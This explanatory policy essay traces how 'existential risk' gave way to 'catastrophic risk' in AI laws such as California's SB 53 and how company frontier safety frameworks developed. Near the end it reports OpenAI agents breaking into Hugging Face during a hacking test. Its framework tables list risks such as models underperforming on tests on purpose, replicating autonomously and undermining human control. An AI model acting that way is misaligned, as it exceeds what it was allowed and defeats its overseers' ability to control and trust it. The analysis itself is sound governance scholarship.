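| Policy windows | A problem, a proposal and a political moment that coincide | Uptake follows accidents, elections and active advocates, and the same proposal may return under another name |
| Gap, overlap, misalignment | What officials think is wrong with their present concepts | A perceived gap favours a new term; an overlap produces rivalry between departments; a misalignment goes unnoticed |

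## "Existential risk" and its replacement by "catastrophic risk"

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two years later California enacted an enforceable law on the most capable AI models that addresses this concern under a different name and on a much smaller scale. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", and the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

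### Origins in philosophy and online communities

People worried about existential risk from AI before the term existed. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly efficient machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" nearer. A few years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that can design better machines soon leave human ability far behind.

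The moral argument came from philosophy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual definition, a threat that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which nobody dies, such as a world dictatorship that can never be overthrown. AI was one of many risks he listed, along with nuclear war, engineered pathogens and asteroids.

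Few university departments studied these questions, and the people who took them seriously built what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* calls their own intellectual ecosystem. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed, 2023) describes how Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University began to map this ecosystem in spring 2022. They read the founding texts of existential-risk studies and traced their links to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and to effective altruism, a movement that asks how to do the most good with limited resources. They then listed the research, fellowships and institutions funded by donors in the field.

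Their full study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argues that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Four activities held it together:

- **Online forums and career advice.** A student who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could find others to discuss it with on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. The non-profit 80,000 Hours would then advise the student on jobs in the field.
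- **Forecasting.** Organisations paid forecasters to predict when models would reach particular benchmarks. When a model beat a forecast, some in the field took it as a reason to spend more on safety research.
- **Research.** Topics included unexpected abilities in larger models and methods of aligning AI systems with human values.
- **Prize competitions.** Some offered up to $1 million in total, and organisers increasingly attached them to academic computer science conferences.

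Much of the money came from a few donors. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, gave grants to many organisations, researchers and media projects in the field. It dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt later that year, but the community continued. The steadiest large donor was the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, which a co-founder of Facebook finances.

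Ahmed found that effective altruists and longtermists made up most of the advocates of AI safety, but that a growing number of newcomers had no tie to either movement. The newcomers passed through the same forums, fellowships and conferences, so they learned the same vocabulary. Many then took jobs in AI companies, universities and policy organisations. A philosopher's term could plausibly reach ministers this way, though the study does not trace any phrase into an official document. Ahmed is a critic of the field, and she describes the disaster it fears as hundreds of years away, which does not match the views of many of its members. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, thought that machines might surpass human intelligence in five to twenty years.

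### The extinction statement

Governments had noticed the concern before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. In 2016 the White House discussed superintelligent AI in a report, and concluded that concerns about it should have little influence on current policy. The British government was more receptive. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broadly human abilities whose goals conflict with people's own. It also planned to work with national security and defence officials to prevent "catastrophic risks". The British government was therefore already using the language of catastrophic risk and national security, which lawmakers later adopted, alongside the researchers' own terms.

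In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that asked for much less. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

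By comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, the drafters linked it to dangers that were already taken more seriously. Covid-19 had just killed millions of people, and the older signatories had grown up with the threat of nuclear war. Both dangers had treaties, international agencies and permanent budgets, and politicians could worry about them without risking ridicule. In Snow and colleagues' terms, the comparison was an attempt at bridging. The signatories also did not have to show that AI was equally likely to kill people, because they claimed only that it deserved the same priority.

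The sentence defines a problem but does not identify who is causing it or propose a remedy beyond "mitigating" the risk. A researcher who wanted to halt development and a chief executive racing to build the next model could therefore both sign it. That would have been impossible if the drafters had said who was endangering humanity.

Von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning almost word for word in her speech that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Seconds later, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), she praised voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Extinction had reached the first rung of the ladder of uptake with its original meaning intact, but the voluntary rules presented alongside it required little of the companies.

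In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, intended or not, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention extinction or existential risk. Governments as different as those of China and the United States could accept "catastrophic" without taking a position on whether AI might end human history, and the declaration imposed no duties.

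### From declaration to statute

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have created enforceable duties. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft it. The Center had warned of extinction in May 2023, and nine months later it was backing a bill about countable harms. This is the best evidence that the proposers at least partly chose the new vocabulary themselves, as Skinner's account of the innovating ideologist would predict, rather than having it forced on them by hostile legislators.

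The label changed several times, but the harms it covered changed less. According to an analysis of an early draft for the California State Senate, the bill's key term was "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. By the time the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, the term was "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and asked a group of experts for a report. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* recounts that the experts recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protection in June 2025. Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

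New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, keeping the term "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The table gives the June 2025 version.

| Text | Term | Casualties | Damage | Routes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Catastrophic harm | No figure | No figure | Misuse or problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
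| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", without a figure | At least $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; unsupervised acts that would be crimes if a human did them; other grave harms of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | The same classes of weapon; acts without meaningful human intervention that would be crimes if a human did them |
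| SB 53, in force since 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with the same classes of weapon; unsupervised cyberattacks and certain serious crimes; evading the control of the developer or user |

The entry for SB 1047 follows the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The figures for SB 53 come from the statute (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025), which defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material". An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators later lowered it to 50 but did not change the monetary threshold.

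These details determine which disasters each bill covers. Suppose that terrorists follow a model's advice and release a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. All three bills cover this in principle, but SB 53 makes an exception if a source other than an AI model already offered substantially similar information to the public (Mayer Brown, 2025). Suppose instead that human hackers follow a model's instructions, shut down a power grid and cause $700 million of damage. SB 1047 would have covered this attack, but SB 53 does not, because the damage is below $1 billion and because its clause on cyberattacks applies only to a model that acts without meaningful human supervision.

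Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) points out that SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident. A model that defrauds a million households of $2,000 each does $2 billion of damage, but would probably fall outside the law because each fraud is separate. A model that escapes its developer's control counts only if the escape could contribute to death or damage on the required scale. SB 53 also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which may exclude some military accidents.

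Human extinction would meet every threshold in the table. The permanent dictatorship Bostrom describes might meet none of them if it came about without mass killing or large-scale destruction of property. SB 1047's last category, other grave harms of comparable severity, might have covered it, but SB 53 has no such category.

The remedy also became milder between the two Californian bills. SB 1047 would have banned developers from putting a model to commercial or public use if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it could cause critical harm, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53 contains neither rule. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and developers to report serious incidents, and it allows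 fines of up to $1 million per violation. It reaches the top of the ladder of uptake, but with disclosure requirements instead of a conditional ban.

### What a countable harm includes and leaves out

Legislators have good reasons to prefer a numerical definition, because courts can apply it and a company's lawyers can use it to work out which risks the company must assess. A vague definition would give those lawyers a reason to challenge the law.

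Numbers also help to assemble a majority, because a senator who regards superintelligence as science fiction can still vote to prevent an engineered epidemic. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature told members that a frontier model could help to cure a disease or "design the next pandemic". The 2023 statement had compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Californian bills gave that analogy a concrete legal function by treating biological and nuclear weapons as things that AI might help somebody to build.

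Existing agencies know how to respond to a large accident. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, they have 15 days, and the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The new law thus treats a runaway AI model partly as another disaster the state should prepare for. It also pre-empts new local rules on developers' "management of catastrophic risk", so the term limits what city councils can regulate, even if they want stricter rules.

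SB 53's threshold does not account for how far a harm exceeds it. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and another has a 50 per cent chance of killing 100. The expected number of deaths is 80 million for the first model and 50 for the second, and on Parfit's view the difference is larger still. Both models meet the threshold, and the law gives their developers the same duties. A statute could have set stricter duties for larger harms, just as many criminal codes grade offences, but SB 53 has a single tier.

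Fines, lawsuits and incident reports can make companies more careful after an accident, and aviation regulators have greatly improved safety by studying crashes. But extinction would leave nobody to apply these remedies or learn from what happened. Many researchers who worry about extinction therefore want governments to intervene before anyone trains a dangerous model, whereas most duties in SB 53 concern what developers publish and report.

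Losing the distinction between existential and catastrophic risk may matter less in practice than in philosophy. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen and protecting the model from theft are useful whether the feared epidemic would kill a thousand people or everyone. Where the two risks call for the same precautions, a campaigner gives up little by accepting the lower death toll as the threshold. The precautions differ over how fast AI should be developed and whether companies should build superintelligence at all, and counting casualties doesn't naturally lead to those questions.

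Existential-risk scholars already had an intermediate term, "global catastrophic risk". In a 2008 volume of that title, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that a disaster with 10 million deaths would clearly qualify and one with 10,000 would not. California's threshold of 50 deaths is 200,000 times lower than 10 million. Relative to "existential risk", California's change is a case of absorption, because it expresses the concern in an older term that emergency planners and insurers already used. It looks more like redefinition when compared with the scholars' own "global catastrophic risk", because California kept the word "catastrophic" but applied it to much smaller disasters.

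### The dispute over diversion

To many critics, the trouble with the frame is that it has been too successful. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, set out the positions in this dispute by comparing three "sociotechnical imaginaries", collective visions of the future that technology should bring. They chose one text for each:

- **Existential risk.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, argues in *The Problem* that misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity, deliberately or as a side effect. It calls for an international "off switch" for development.
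- **Acceleration.** In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen presents technology as the only lasting source of growth and treats regulation as an obstacle to human flourishing.
- **Critical AI scholarship.** The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, is concerned with harm to marginalised communities today. It wants those communities to share in research, and defends the choice not to build a harmful system.

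Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three groups describe the future as more or less settled unless society adopts their own remedy. They say it is unclear how such visions reach policymakers and leave that question to future interviews. One text per group is also a small sample. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is among the most pessimistic organisations in its field. The Center for AI Safety shares its fear of extinction, but backed a bill that would have let companies keep building larger models.

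Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues that the existential frame serves the AI industry. He contrasts AI executives with American cigarette companies, which responded to evidence of harm in 1953 by calling for more research. He says AI executives instead talk up future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He points out that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in 2023 but did not pause. He also claims that before 2023 policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven harms.

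The history is less tidy than this. The British strategy of 2021 came out well before the executives' statements, and the White House report of 2016 had at least considered superintelligence. Historians of tobacco can quote internal company papers revealed by lawsuits, but Kayser-Bril offers no such documents for AI and allows that the executives probably never planned the strategy together. The companies' lobbying is also ambiguous. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 although its chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Critics can read this as insincerity, but it also suggests that the frame can lead to laws the industry does not want.

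Bareis and colleagues argue against the frame from a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, drawn from a search of two academic databases in September 2024. They found bold claims with little support, a habit of describing AI as a person, and little interest in infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. Their method excluded the books, blogs and reports where much of this debate takes place, a gap they partly acknowledge, so the papers they reviewed may not be the ones that persuaded officials. They also say that Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, which is hard to reconcile with Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading of him as an opponent of such fears.

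Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction diverts the public's attention from present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about different kinds of harm.

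Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the diversion claim, which holds that people have a fixed amount of worry, so reading about one danger makes them worry less about others.

A survey participant can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a legislative committee has limited staff and can only hold so many hearings and pass so many bills in a session. Legislators also hear from lobbyists and advisers for years, which a few headlines in an online survey do not replicate well. To find out whether the existential risk frame diverts governments from problems such as bias, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and laws before and after the frame came into use.

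The legislative record partly supports each side. Ahmed observes that President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act, a law with roots in wartime mobilisation, for the largest models, but offered vaguer "standards" and "guidelines" for harms to workers and minorities. The law firm Goodwin notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe and does not deal with bias, misinformation or privacy. But in the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic harms, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several against deepfakes.

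### Existential risk in a share prospectus

The term "existential risk" reappeared on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its first sale of shares. In it, the company warned investors that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, the company attributed the concern to policymakers, regulators, researchers and people within its own organisation.

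American securities law requires a company to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares, and Anthropic did so at unusual length. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing of the social media company Meta. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary matters such as key staff, customers and the supply of computing power.

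A columnist in Mint counted three mentions of "existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's prospectus and 22 of national security. He concluded that Washington will control access to the strongest models and that talk of extinction misses the point. His count is weak evidence because he does not explain how he made it, and he compared an exact four-word phrase with a general term that appears in many legal contexts. Anthropic also had a particular reason to discuss national security. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply-chain risk", after it refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

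The filing's wording is more informative than the count. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger of extinction seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment failures as routine problems. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. Journalists who compared the filing with other prospectuses found its warnings extraordinary. Both descriptions are fair, since Mowshowitz was comparing it with what people in the AI safety community say to each other.

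The prospectus still describes the problem as a danger to humanity, but it is written for shareholders, and the remedy it offers is disclosure. Anthropic warned that a serious accident anywhere in the industry could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation, which would hurt its business. It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. By Entman's functions this is a redefinition, even though the prospectus keeps the philosophers' term word for word. Securities law requires Anthropic to describe the risk accurately but does not limit how much of it the company takes.

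## "Frontier AI" and the company safety framework

SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, is officially titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and its main requirement is that developers publish a "frontier AI framework". AI companies and researchers close to them had given both terms their present meaning only about two years earlier. The statute does not use the much older term "existential risk".

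### Origin of the term

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda. He said OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Another researcher asked him for a source, which prompted Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, to look for one. She reports her findings in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023).

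The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it listed "frontier" as an adjective for whatever is at the leading edge of research. Its earliest example, from 1955, is about guided missiles. This sense is complimentary and has roots in the American myth of the western frontier. The full phrase began to appear in the news database Nexis around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted more work on "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic articles Nerlich found, from 2019, were by Chinese authors writing about medicine and finance. All of them used the phrase neutrally, for advanced research in general. Nerlich's search was quick and she asks for more research, but it shows that OpenAI did not invent the phrase.

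The term "frontier AI" became linked to danger in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, applied it to highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper called such models hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, misuse is difficult to prevent and the capabilities spread. A few days later Anderljung and two colleagues repeated the definition, slightly reworded, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included designing chemical weapons and evading human control.

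The term spread within weeks. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its announcement defined frontier AI in the same words as the institute's post. This matching definition is much better evidence of borrowing than the shared term alone. Stilgoe was therefore wrong about the phrase but closer to the truth about its official meaning, although most of the paper's authors did not work for OpenAI.

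### Danger, capability and computing power

| Text | What counts as frontier AI |
|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones |
| UK taskforce, September 2023 | Highly capable foundation models that could severely threaten public safety and global security |
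| UK summit, November 2023 | Highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some smaller models derived from them |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |

The British government used two of these definitions within about two months. A model that translates perfectly between 200 languages but can do nothing dangerous would be frontier AI under the summit's definition but not the taskforce's.

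A definition that mentions danger gives the reason for regulating these models, but it is hard to apply. If dangerous capabilities arise unexpectedly, a regulator has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. The summit's definition avoids this problem, but someone has to rank the models, and the ranking changes every few months. The Frontier Model Forum's definition, read literally, covered no existing model on the day the companies announced it.

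State legislators defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which a developer can estimate before training begins. But the threshold is fixed, so ordinary models will exceed it as computing gets cheaper, and a developer with a more efficient method could build a leading model below it. SB 53 therefore requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. It also reserves its heavier duties, including the safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

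California's legislators removed danger from the definition of a frontier model and put it in a separate definition of catastrophic risk. This mildly redefines the term as the 2023 paper used it, but is closer to adopting the summit's usage. The term has also reached the highest level of uptake, because the state can fine frontier developers.

### The case against the word

Gina Helfrich argued in 2024 that people should reject the term "frontier AI". She objected that it has a murky definition, promotes hype and may have colonial implications, according to the summary in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025).

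The first objection has lost some force in California, where a company's lawyers can look up the number, but the definitions in the table still disagree. The second has probably become stronger, because "frontier" is still a compliment and a law about frontier developers shows investors which companies lead the field. Few companies would want to be known as developers of hazardous models. The colonial objection is that the word makes pressing forward seem natural and suggests empty land that belongs to whoever arrives first, which was false of the American West.

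The flattering sense also helps explain why the term succeeded. Nerlich compares the term to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. It could mean "pioneering" to a minister who wanted investment and "dangerous" to a researcher who feared extinction. It also singled out a few companies, so legislators could assure start-ups and hospitals that a bill was not aimed at them. The main alternative, the EU's "general-purpose AI", covers many more models. Officials had no older word for only the newest models of a few companies, and this lack is close to what Hopster calls a conceptual gap.

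### From responsible scaling to a legal duty

The company safety framework began with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published on 19 September 2023. Anthropic based the policy's AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. If tests showed, for example, that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. If the safeguards were not ready, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

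OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies dropped the phrase "responsible scaling", which implies that scaling will continue, but still paired dangerous capabilities with safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment.

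At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such a document before the next summit, and others joined later. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable. The signatories also kept the last resort, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not hold its risks below the thresholds. These documents became commonly known as "safety frameworks". The Seoul text has no shared scale like Anthropic's levels, so each company decides for itself how much risk is intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that published a framework and six, including Mistral AI, that signed but did not publish one.

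SB 53 made the promise a legal duty for large developers. The vetoed SB 1047 had called the document a "safety and security protocol", and SB 53's "frontier AI framework" is closer to the companies' own term. A large developer must write a framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer sets thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, guards against theft and manages the dangers of using its models internally. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. (The EU's Code of Practice also asks its signatories for frameworks, which they submit to a regulator.)

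California's SB 53 leaves out the last resort agreed in Seoul. It requires a developer to describe how it decides whether to deploy a model, but no test result obliges the developer to stop. The law also gives developers a reason to promise little, because a company that writes "we will pause" can violate its framework much more easily than one that writes "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

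### The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. The new version removed Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

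Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead provides for a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding such flaws. The company set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and reported success in October. The public can check whether the company met a dated goal, but missing the date does not stop a training run.

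Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to such commitments by AI companies. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, and had contrasted it with vaguer promises about not pushing AI capabilities forward.

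Anthropic's argument has some force, because if one company stops and its rivals do not, less careful developers may build the same models anyway. But the competition was predictable in 2023, and the promise was valuable because keeping it could be expensive. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length. They find that xAI and Google DeepMind did not do this when they weakened parts of their own frameworks in 2025.

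SB 53 was no obstacle, since it does not require a commitment to pause. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. In May 2026, OpenAI also announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation and went further than the law in places. The new document uses "systemic" risk to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. The company safety framework has thus split into one document for regulators and another for the company's own decisions.

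OpenAI paused in 2026 without having promised to. That July, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this incident and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Preparedness Framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. The threshold seems to have had some influence, but the break-in preceded the announcement, so it is hard to know what the threshold would have achieved alone. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry. Anthropic had cited the same disadvantage to justify dropping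 its promise.

### Which risks the companies track

A company's staff can still worry about a risk that its framework omits, but the framework will not delay a release because of that risk.

| Framework | Main tracked risks | Other risks under study | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; deliberate underperformance in tests; autonomous replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | Persuasion removed; nuclear and radiological risks downgraded |
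| Anthropic, as applied in August 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings | Cyber operations, in the 2025 policy | Thresholds for AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons revised in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research | Reasoning that could help a model to undermine human control | Harmful manipulation added in 2025; autonomy dropped as a separate category |
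| Meta, 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | None named | Meta says it may add new categories |

OpenAI's categories come from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's main categories come from its *Risk Report* (2026). The companies agree most about weapons and least about influence over people's beliefs.

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk, and a "high" score would have blocked a model's release. OpenAI gave its o1 model a "medium" score for persuasion and released it. In April 2025 the company moved persuasion out of the framework and adopted criteria requiring tracked risks to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion failed, but the last is a likely candidate, since propaganda usually works slowly and a society can sometimes recover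 from it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its list of risks five months later. It is concerned that somebody could cause severe harm by using a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The new name excludes ordinary advertising and mentions harm explicitly, which makes the risk look more like the others on the list.

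Coggins and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The same concern therefore led to three remedies. OpenAI polices how people use its products, Google DeepMind tests models for the capability, and the EU forbids certain practices. All three had much the same facts about what models can do, so how they classified manipulation strongly influenced how they responded.

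### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 per cent if it meets the highest possible standard. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked the results for consistency.

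Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Meta scored 21 per cent, Google DeepMind 20, and Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that lack of know-how explains only part of the gap. No framework scored above 10 per cent for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. None included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

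The scores measure what companies wrote, so they can overrate a company that ignores its promises or underrate a careful one that writes little. They do not show whether a company's thresholds are sensible, and they depend on SaferAI's view of good risk management. AI Lab Watch, another project, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the commitment to pause.

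The study is probably most useful for its comparison of successive versions. In February 2025 xAI published a draft committing to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. In the August version it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents and "may" notify the authorities. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, so readers of the August version alone would not have known they had existed. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

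Coggins and colleagues examined OpenAI's framework of April 2025 in more depth. They used a method from the study of technology to analyse what the framework allows, encourages, requests, demands or refuses. They also compared it with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI asked for systematic evaluation of capabilities that fell under only three of the 24, and covered only some of the risks within those three. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee can reverse his decisions. Coggins and colleagues doubt the committee's independence because they believe he helps to lead it, but he had left it in September 2024, before OpenAI published this framework. They conclude that the framework does not guarantee any mitigation.

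Coggins and colleagues say that the framework demands nothing because it is only a PDF file, but a statute is also only a text until somebody enforces it. OpenAI does say that systems with "high" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. The stronger point is that OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The study was written in 2025, and since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it.

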